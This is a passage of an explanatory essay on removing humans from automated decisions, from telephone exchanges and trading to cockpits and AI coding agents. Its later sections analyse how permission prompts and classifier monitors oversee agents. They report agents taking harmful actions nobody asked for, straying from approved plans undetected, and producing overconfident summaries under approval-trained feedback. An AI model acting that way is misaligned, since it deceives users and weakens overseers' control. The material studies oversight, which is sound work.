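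Feigenbaum and Gross show with a simple model why replacing the operators alone might not have paid. A firm has several activities, such as billing and repairs. Each consists of its own task and a task that all of them share, here connecting calls. Automating either task reduces the cost of an activity by α/2. The activity also costs β less when both tasks use the same method, whether by hand or by machine. Its cost is then:

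- 1 − β if people do both tasks
- 1 − α/2 if machines do only the shared task
- 1 − α − β if machines do both

With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, replacing only the operators would raise costs from 0.85 to 0.90, while automating everything would cut them to 0.65, a drop of almost a quarter. The genetic code is stuck for the same reason, but AT&T could plan the whole change and pay for it in advance.

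Entrenchment explains the first decades of delay better than the later ones. By 1930 AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, and 32% of its telephones had dials. That share reached 60% in 1940, but small towns changed over much later. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly changed over, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of smaller ones. A town with a tenth as many subscribers has only about a hundredth as many possible connections, so the machines saved far less there. AT&T being a regulated monopoly probably wasn't the main cause of the delay, because the change was also slow where the state ran the telephones, lasting from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

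Where telephone service was automated, the change was abrupt. In cities of up to 100,000 people, it cut the number of operators by nearly half, while the number of clerks and mechanics grew. The remaining operators tended to be older and more experienced, and they handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which still needed judgment.

The women who lost their jobs often did badly. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed more than 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees because most women changed their surname when they married. Operators whose city had switched to dial were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Younger women who entered the labour market afterwards found other jobs, such as typing and restaurant work, and their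 overall employment did not fall.

### How trading became too fast for people

At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), brokers used to carry customers' orders across the floor to a specialist, who matched buyers with sellers and had a duty to trade when one side was missing. Specialists published their price quotes by hand until 2003, when the exchange began phasing in software that issued a new quote whenever the list of orders changed.

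A trade needs little more than a stock, a quantity and a price, and a machine can supply these as well as a person can. Rival electronic markets used machines to do this, and a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2005 gave them a further advantage. Under the rule, a market generally had to respect a better price elsewhere only if a computer could trade at that price immediately, so traders could bypass slower, human quotes.

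According to the SEC, a small order at the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25%. Speed was only one reason for the loss, but the exchange would probably have lost even more if every trade had still had to wait for a specialist. People take about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. By 2010, the fastest trading firms' computers could respond in well under a hundredth of that time.

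### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report that September. It traced the start of the crash to an investment fund that wanted to protect itself against falling prices. The fund set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

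The fund instructed its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume often means there are many willing buyers, but that afternoon fast trading firms were buying contracts and reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, and it finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, partly managed by hand, had taken more than five hours.

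The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., computers at CME, the exchange where it traded, paused trading for five seconds. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* explains that this "stop logic" prevents a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders can submit new orders for the exchange to match against those already waiting. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

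People had chosen the trigger and the length of the pause beforehand, so nobody at CME had to decide that afternoon whether to pause. The system paused trading 77 times in 2010. CME Group (2010) said that this and its other automatic limits had worked as designed. The exchange had an interest in saying so, but the regulators' advisers also thought the pause had worked, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. They warned that a five-second pause might be too short after major news. A person can notice in that time that trading has stopped, but can hardly find out why.

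Individual shares did worse. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to judge whether the prices were real and whether to resume. Some carried on, but others cut back or withdrew. Each decision to withdraw may have been sensible, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. People also had a role afterwards, when the exchanges cancelled these trades.

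How much the fund's program contributed to the crash is still disputed. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to placing orders he intended to cancel, including some on the day of the crash.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its systems cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The people watching those systems didn't prevent the loss (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

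Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally counted completed trades and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and never retested the old function. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

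Staff had several chances to intervene:

- Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails mentioned the router and an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.
- Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no warnings and ran late when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion.
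- Technicians tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers behave like the eighth.

In Manheim and Homewood's terms, Knight had oversight during the crisis but little control. Staff who recognised the danger had no written procedure for disconnecting the router, and the limits were not linked to anything that could block an order. The SEC concluded that a second technician could have prevented the event by checking the installation. That check would have taken place before trading began, when a ten-minute delay would have done almost no harm.

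At Knight, a person also had to formally sign off on the trading controls. A US rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, and requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, and didn't notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

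### Limits that people set and machines apply

Regulators used three kinds of limit to slow or stop automated trading at chosen points, rather than bringing back a person to approve each trade. The oldest is the market-wide halt, which US exchanges first adopted after the crash of October 1987. The version in force on 6 May 2010 was not triggered that day, because the Dow Jones index fell by at most about 9% and the first halt required a 10% fall. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 at most times of the trading day has stopped all trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020.

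Price bands do the same for single shares. For most large companies, the band is 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, exchanges reject trades below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, exchanges stop trading in the share for five minutes, which gives people time to look for a reason.

The third kind is the limit that a broker's computers must apply before an order leaves the firm. Knight broke the rule that requires this limit. If Knight had linked its $2 million limit to its router, the router could have stopped sending orders long before the positions reached billions of dollars.

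People influence all these limits when they choose the numbers but, like the designers of the Dutch student grant system, they can make one mistake that affects every case. On 24 August 2015, price bands caused 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value the funds while trading in some of those shares was halted. The exchanges later revised the rules for reopening trading.

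### Did the people on the floor still matter?

The NYSE kept some of its floor traders after computers took over most trading. The number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*. On 23 March 2020, the exchange closed the floor because of COVID-19 while electronic trading continued, which created a natural test of the floor traders' influence.

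*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE shares that had lost their floor traders with similar shares that had never relied on them. Both groups faced the same pandemic, so a difference that appeared when the floor closed probably came from the closure. The gap between buying and selling prices widened for the NYSE shares, and their pricing errors grew by 2% to 6%, according to the UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*. Roesch says floor trading helps because traders who meet in person exchange information that electronic systems do not carry, and because clients can let a broker use some judgment. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the exchange sets a single price for many orders at once.

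Edwin Hu and Dermot Murphy reached a less favourable view of the floor in *Vestigial Tails?*, which compares the NYSE's closing auction with Nasdaq's all-electronic one. The NYSE let floor brokers submit orders after the deadline for everyone else, and most investors could not see those orders until five minutes before the close. Price changes in the NYSE's closing auction were more likely to reverse afterwards than in Nasdaq's, which suggests that the closing price had been wrong. A 2020 version of the paper found that closing auctions improved while the floor was shut.

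The two studies measure different things, and both could be right. Floor brokers may improve prices during the day by talking to one another, while their exclusive right to place late orders makes the closing price worse. But it is hard to infer the value of human judgment from what happens when people leave, because customers may need a floor broker for his understanding of the market or only for that right. In the second case, an exchange could give the same right to a computer and lose nothing.

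### From five people in the cockpit to two

Some long-distance airliners of the 1950s carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. The flight engineer sat at a panel of dials and switches behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure.

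US rules required a flight engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds until 1965. Manufacturers could then omit the position if they showed that two pilots could handle the workload. The Boeing 737 passed this test in 1967, but the main American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, persuaded some airlines to put a third person in the cockpit anyway. By 1981 Boeing was preparing the larger 757 and 767, whose computers monitored the aircraft's systems and alerted the pilots to faults. The union objected to flying them with two-person crews and threatened a strike.

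President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981 to decide whether the new aircraft needed a third crew member. It reported in July that two people could fly them safely and that adding a third was not justified on safety grounds. The union accepted the result, and Boeing removed the flight engineer's station from 767s it had already begun to build. The Australian airline Ansett, under pressure from its unions, still took its 767s with the station, although the aircraft no longer needed a flight engineer.

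Flying has become much safer since 1981, which counts against the fear that two pilots could not cope without a flight engineer. It doesn't prove that removing the flight engineer helped, because engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training also improved.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper about the people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

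Both are harder than they look. Experiments since the 1940s had shown that even motivated people start to miss rare events after about half an hour of watching for them. If the computer also decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer uses. A person who has practised a manual task makes small, well-timed corrections, while someone out of practice overcorrects and has to wait to see what each action does. Knowledge also fades when it is rarely used. When the machine hands over control, the operator needs time to work out what is going on. The situation is also likely to be unusual, since the machine could handle the usual ones, so an operator with less practice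 than before may need more skill.

Bainbridge noted that the first generation of supervisors had learned by doing the work manually, but their successors would not have that experience. Simulators could help, but they can't be programmed with faults that nobody has imagined. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

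Operators can keep their formal authority to make decisions while losing the skill to make them well.

### What pilots forget

Experiments in flight simulators support part of Bainbridge's argument. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation turned off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual flying were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said their minds tended to wander during automated flight did worse at these tasks.

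Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found larger differences in manual flying in 2016, when they asked 126 airline pilots to fly a simulated landing approach without automatic help. Pilots with less recent practice flew less precisely. Long-haul crews did worse than short-haul crews, who make many more landings. The researchers did not assign pilots to routes at random, so age and other differences may explain some of the gap. Their result is compatible with Casner's, because a skill can decline and still be good enough for an ordinary flight.

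The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how little time pilots may have when an autopilot hands over control. Ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised this, though a stall warning sounded repeatedly, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two pilots in the cockpit had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and recommended such training. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

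This kind of practice gives up some of the automation's precision to preserve a skill for emergencies. Lo and Zhao's model of people who keep the ability to manage without AI involves the same trade-off. An airline has both a regulator and its passengers' safety as reasons to pay for the practice, while an office that supervises software seldom has either.

### Flying with one pilot

Manufacturers have proposed removing another person from the cockpit for part of the flight. Long-haul airliners now carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two remain in the cockpit. Under "extended minimum crew operations", one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other slept, so two pilots might be enough for flights that now need three. Airbus has worked on the idea with the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific. A later step would be flying the whole route with one pilot.

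The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to lead a study of both plans. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpit designs nobody could sufficiently show that even the first plan would be as safe as flying with two pilots. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and nobody would be there to catch their mistakes. A sleeping colleague would need time after waking to think clearly and understand the situation, which is Bainbridge's handover problem in an extreme form. EASA has since turned to new cockpit technology that might first make two-pilot flights safer.

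The study found insufficient evidence that flying with one pilot would be as safe as flying with two, though it did not find that it would certainly be more dangerous. Under EASA's approach, that is enough to keep the second pilot. Whoever wants to remove the second pilot must show that safety would be equal, and airlines do not have to show that the second pilot prevents a given number of accidents. A welfare agency, by contrast, could remove its investigators first and learn the consequences later.

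Pilots' unions also have a financial interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit. They had a similar interest in 1981, when the task force rejected their argument. Better technology could in principle satisfy EASA's test one day, as the 767's computers satisfied the task force.

### Why the three histories differ

| | Telephone operators | Floor traders | Cockpit crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| What depended on the person | Telephones, numbers, billing, prices and buildings | Mainly the exchange's own procedures and some privileges | Cockpit design, training, emergency procedures and certification |
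| Time in which a person had to act | Seconds | Less than human reaction time | Seconds in an emergency, often longer |
| Cost of a typical serious error | A failed or misdirected call | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Up to hundreds of lives |
| Who could forbid the change | Regulators could delay it through prices | The SEC, whose rules favoured fast markets | Aviation authorities, while unions could strike |
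| What people do now | Help with unusual calls | Set limits, investigate halts, trade at the margin | Supervise, and take over when automation fails |

Telephone companies were slow to automate mainly because so much else depended on their operators, even though an operator's decisions were simple and an error did little harm. This fits the earlier prediction about entrenched parts. In trading, errors could do great harm, but people were still removed from the process because someone who needed a second to respond could not prevent an error that took a thousandth of a second. The limits that replaced them protect the market only against dangers that someone foresaw and specified.

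In a cockpit, errors can do great harm, a person has enough time to help, and a regulator can forbid a change for all airlines at once. The NYSE could not keep its traders at the centre of the market on its own, because customers could send their orders to a faster exchange. An airline cannot offer cheaper flights than its competitors by removing the second pilot, because none of them is allowed to. Pilots are also on board, so they share the consequences of a bad decision with their passengers, whereas a supervisor of trading software usually risks only a job.

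Three cases are too few to separate these influences fully. The removal of the flight engineer shows that even a strong authority doesn't preserve a human position indefinitely. In 1981 the task force could draw on years of accident records from smaller jets with two-person crews, and the Federal Aviation Administration certified the 767 for a two-person crew only in July 1982, after Boeing had built and tested it. When software changes every few weeks, a regulator has much less time to gather such a record on each version.

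## Are people being taken out of the decisions of AI agents now?

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing files, running commands and sending messages. The company that sells the agent chooses when it must ask a person for permission, and users can usually change that setting. No outside authority controls this in the way that a regulator decides whether an airline can remove the second pilot. In software development, where people use agents most, both companies and users have reduced how often agents ask. Some other institutions have recently tried to keep people involved in decisions.

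### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to pause before many of its actions and show the user the command for approval. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them. The approval rate alone can't show how many users read the commands before approving them.

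Many users no longer saw the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off. By June 2026, almost half of the people who ran Claude Code from a command line had also written standing rules that approved commands in advance, most of them so broad that few commands still triggered a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users made these changes themselves, while the work they gave the agent became more valuable. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% in the seven months to April 2026.

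### What 1,053 testers noticed

To measure how well people review these prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky ones, decides.

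| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The table also shows that if the testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943.

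Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something broke, so developers who look after their own company's servers may pay more attention. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers supervise coding agents at work, notes that most research on oversight uses artificial tasks like this one or is purely conceptual. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a useless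 check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode evidently does not block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal.

Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result, but a gap this large would be hard to explain by bias alone. Its second comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves. Among real sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But some users, like Gusto's Chad Kunsman, switch to manual approval specifically for dangerous work, so manual sessions could contain more harm even if people reviewed them better.

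### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Large corporate customers still had to choose it, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In late October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Auto mode's classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program returns to manual approval. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from shutting down processes in bulk, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

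Auto mode adds a check to the quarter of sessions that had no permission prompts, but in the others it removes a person who had formally approved each command. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode. This fits the earlier prediction that customers' choices could make permission requests rarer.

Agents now work much longer without a person. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the earlier default.

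Automatic approval could lead people to run more commands, which would cancel some of the gain in safety. In the test, the testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. If people ran eight times as many commands of the same average risk, about as many dangerous ones would get through as before.

### Where people still say no

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers set further limits. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own code but checks what the agent writes about a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health does not let the agent send messages or emails without asking him. Both men keep the final decision on actions that reach other people, who have not agreed to deal with an unsupervised agent.

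Human decisions also move to the beginning and end of a task. One of Zhou's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three finished pull requests for the morning. Users can ask Claude Code for a plan before a task begins. They reject 39% of plans but 3% of single actions, which suggests that they have more influence at the planning stage.

The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention directly, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a different approach, and a plan contains more that a person might want to change than a routine command does. But judging a plan also depends on what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent. Judging whether a command will damage a database is more technical, and the classifier did better at that in the test.

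Approving a plan gives people influence only if the agent follows it. Research that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced developers often assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Neither shortcut would reveal an agent that departed from its plan in a way the tests don't cover.

### How approving wears people out

Mitchell and colleagues trace this loss of attention to the way companies design agents. Users have to finish their work and guard against the agent's mistakes at the same time. Guarding against mistakes requires following the agent's plans, tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Because approving the agent's frequent requests is almost always right, users also learn to do it without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. Over time, they lose practice in the work they are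 supposed to judge, as Bainbridge warned about operators of automated plants.

It also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and assess AI systems on whether users approve of what they do. If tired users are quicker to approve a short, confident summary than a full account that mentions doubts, a system trained on those approvals would produce more confident summaries. Those summaries would then make the next reviewer less careful. This could happen without any developer intending it, because developers control only the traits they measure, and here they measure whether users approve but not how carefully they review. Nobody has yet measured how strong the loop is.

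The evidence for the rest of the argument varies in strength. Anthropic's testers support the claim that attention falls within a session. There is also good evidence that a machine's suggestion can distort a trained person's judgment. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%. The evidence that people who use agents lose their skills over months or years is weaker, and comes largely from self-reports and studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

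A simple model shows why better AI could make that loss worse. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn when they work through a case that the AI gets wrong, and their skill fades when they leave cases to the machine. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ how much a person learns from a failure, and γ how quickly unused skill fades. To keep their skill constant, people must stay fully engaged in a share of cases equal to

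γ/(φπ + γ).

Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, people must work through half of all cases themselves. If it fails in 1%, they must work through 91%, because they have so few failures to learn from. The effect would disappear only if checking a correct answer taught people as much as finding a mistake.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of carrying out a plan. Anthropic's figures suggest that people do adapt, but partly by turning off the permission requests. Another objection is that AI will become reliable enough to need no human review. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on tired users' approvals could not produce them.

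Auto mode fits the advice in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* better than the title might suggest. Among other measures, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that software handle checks that require no judgment, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. They also recommend that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take turns at the work, and regularly do the task without AI. They acknowledge that users may dislike these extra steps, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. A company that adopted only the automated checks would reduce reviewers' fatigue but do nothing to preserve their skills.

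### Why attentive reviewers become expensive

Even a reviewer who never gets tired may have little reason to read carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, an employer wants a person to check an AI's work but cannot see how carefully the person reads, so it pays for accurate results. As the AI improves, the results are nearly always accurate whether or not anyone reads them, and the pay needed to make careful reading worthwhile rises steeply.

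In the earlier example, a lender loses $20,000 on each wrong loan file. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors by reading carefully and none by approving files unread. The reviewer values the effort of careful reading at $1 a file. The lender pays a bonus for every file that turns out to be correct.

| AI's error rate | Loss that careful reading prevents, per file | Smallest bonus that makes reading worthwhile |
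|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $20 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $2,000 |

In the last row, careful reading raises the chance of a correct file by only 0.0005, so the bonus has to be $1/0.0005 = $2,000, and the lender would pay it on almost every file. Reading would prevent a $10 loss for $1 of effort, so both sides would gain if the lender could see whether the reviewer had read the file. The earlier rule for removing a review took the reviewer's catch rate as given, but in this model the catch rate falls as the AI improves, so the review can fail the test sooner.

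An employer in this position may accept occasional failures and drop the human check. It may also delay adopting better AI, or even prefer a less reliable system to keep people alert, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal.

The main condition is that the employer can reward only results, not attention. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if the employer also cannot fine the reviewer, the necessary pay grows without limit as errors become rarer under any pay scheme, though it may grow more slowly than in the table. The unpredictability of failures also matters. If reviewers know that an AI is weak on, say, self-employed borrowers, they can read those files closely and skip the rest.

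Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant known errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If the lender puts a mistake into 2% of files and pays $100 for each one the reviewer catches, careful reading earns 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 = $1 a file, enough to cover the effort. That figure stays the same however good the AI becomes. The method works only if reviewers cannot distinguish planted errors from real ones. Airports already do something similar, using software to insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

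Real reviewers also care about their reputation, their colleagues and the people their mistakes would hurt, but the model leaves these concerns out. Its assumptions fit Anthropic's paid testers, who had no stake in the outcome, better than they fit an engineer who will have to repair the damage.

### Managing agents becomes a job

By August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Output per person rose in programming, sales and contract work. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

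Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If that waiting time stayed the same, even infinitely fast agents would finish sessions only 1.25 times as fast. Halving the waiting time, with no change in the agents' speed, would make sessions 1.67 times as fast.

That 80% overstates the problem because, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, it counts the time after an employee goes home for the night as a delay. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, so a company might sensibly let many agents wait in order to use its people well.

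Employees responded by changing what they used agents for. The share of interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Meta-work includes managing other agents, writing standing instructions for them, building monitors and checking their output. One product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. After AI took over the writing in spring 2026, the team began writing instructions and tests for the models. Its members no longer choose each greeting, but they now shape how the model behaves in many other conversations.

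These figures come from one company that builds AI and encourages its staff to use it for nearly everything, so they may be an early sign of what other firms will do or an exception. They are also relevant to Bainbridge's warning that later supervisors would never have done the work by hand. Junior staff fell from 21% of Anthropic's technical departments in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of new technical hires to 9%.

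### Firms that want to keep human approval

Some evidence suggests that firms are becoming less willing to remove human review. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys firms about whether they let agents change live systems after automated tests but without human review. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among firms that use autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

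The firms had reason to be cautious. Of those that test their AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the previous year and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

The survey is weak evidence. It had 140 respondents in August, of whom about 118 worked at firms with agents. Even in a random sample of that size, chance could easily move the 56% by nine points in either direction. The respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and the July and August groups were separate, so the results don't show whether any particular firm changed its position. August's group contained more people with the final say over AI purchases, but this does not explain the fall, because in July such people were more willing than average to do without review. The share among them fell even further, from 88% to 61%.

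Another result suggests that the two groups differed in ways that nobody measured. The share of respondents using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it is unlikely that so many firms adopted them within a few weeks. The trend is therefore uncertain, but the August figures are still useful as a snapshot. Among firms with agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes through without review, 24% were preparing to, and 42% expected to keep a person in place.

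### arXiv limits the queue

The clearest case of an institution protecting its human reviewers is arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators decide whether each submission is suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions grew from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. AI tools had removed the practical limit on how fast a person could produce papers.

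On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time with low-quality papers, which delayed other authors' work by days or weeks. The limit followed several narrower measures in the previous year, including endorsements for new authors and one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work.

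Submissions still rose, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A per-person limit doesn't limit the total, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach that figure. The limit also applies to the submitter, not every co-author, as the blogger telescoper (2026) notes, so it hardly restricts a large research group.

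The cap may still have slowed the growth in submissions. October is normally a busy month, and in 2024, with no such cap, submissions rose by about 18% from September, compared with 4% in 2026. One month is too short a period to tell. A better measure of success than the total is whether moderators have more time for each paper and ordinary authors wait less, which could happen even with as many submissions as before.

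Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much research people do. Someone who uses AI and automated laboratories may get results in days that used to take months, and even rejected papers count towards arXiv's new cap. This is a real drawback, and any institution that deliberately keeps a human bottleneck will have a similar one. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

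### Which outcome each case shows

| Case | What happened to the human step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts in Claude Code | Users approved 97%, and testers missed most dangerous commands | Largely nominal |
| Sessions with prompts off or in auto mode | No person approves most single actions | Gone for those actions |
| Plans, finished code and high-stakes changes | People decide less often, about larger matters | Moved, with influence at least over plans |
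| Anthropic's staff | Agents wait for people, who spend more time on instructions and monitoring | Sets the pace, and partly moves |
| Firms in VentureBeat's August survey | 32% had dropped review for some changes, and 42% expected to keep it | Gone in part at some firms, stays at others |
| arXiv's moderation | arXiv restricted submissions to protect the moderators' time | Stays and sets the pace |

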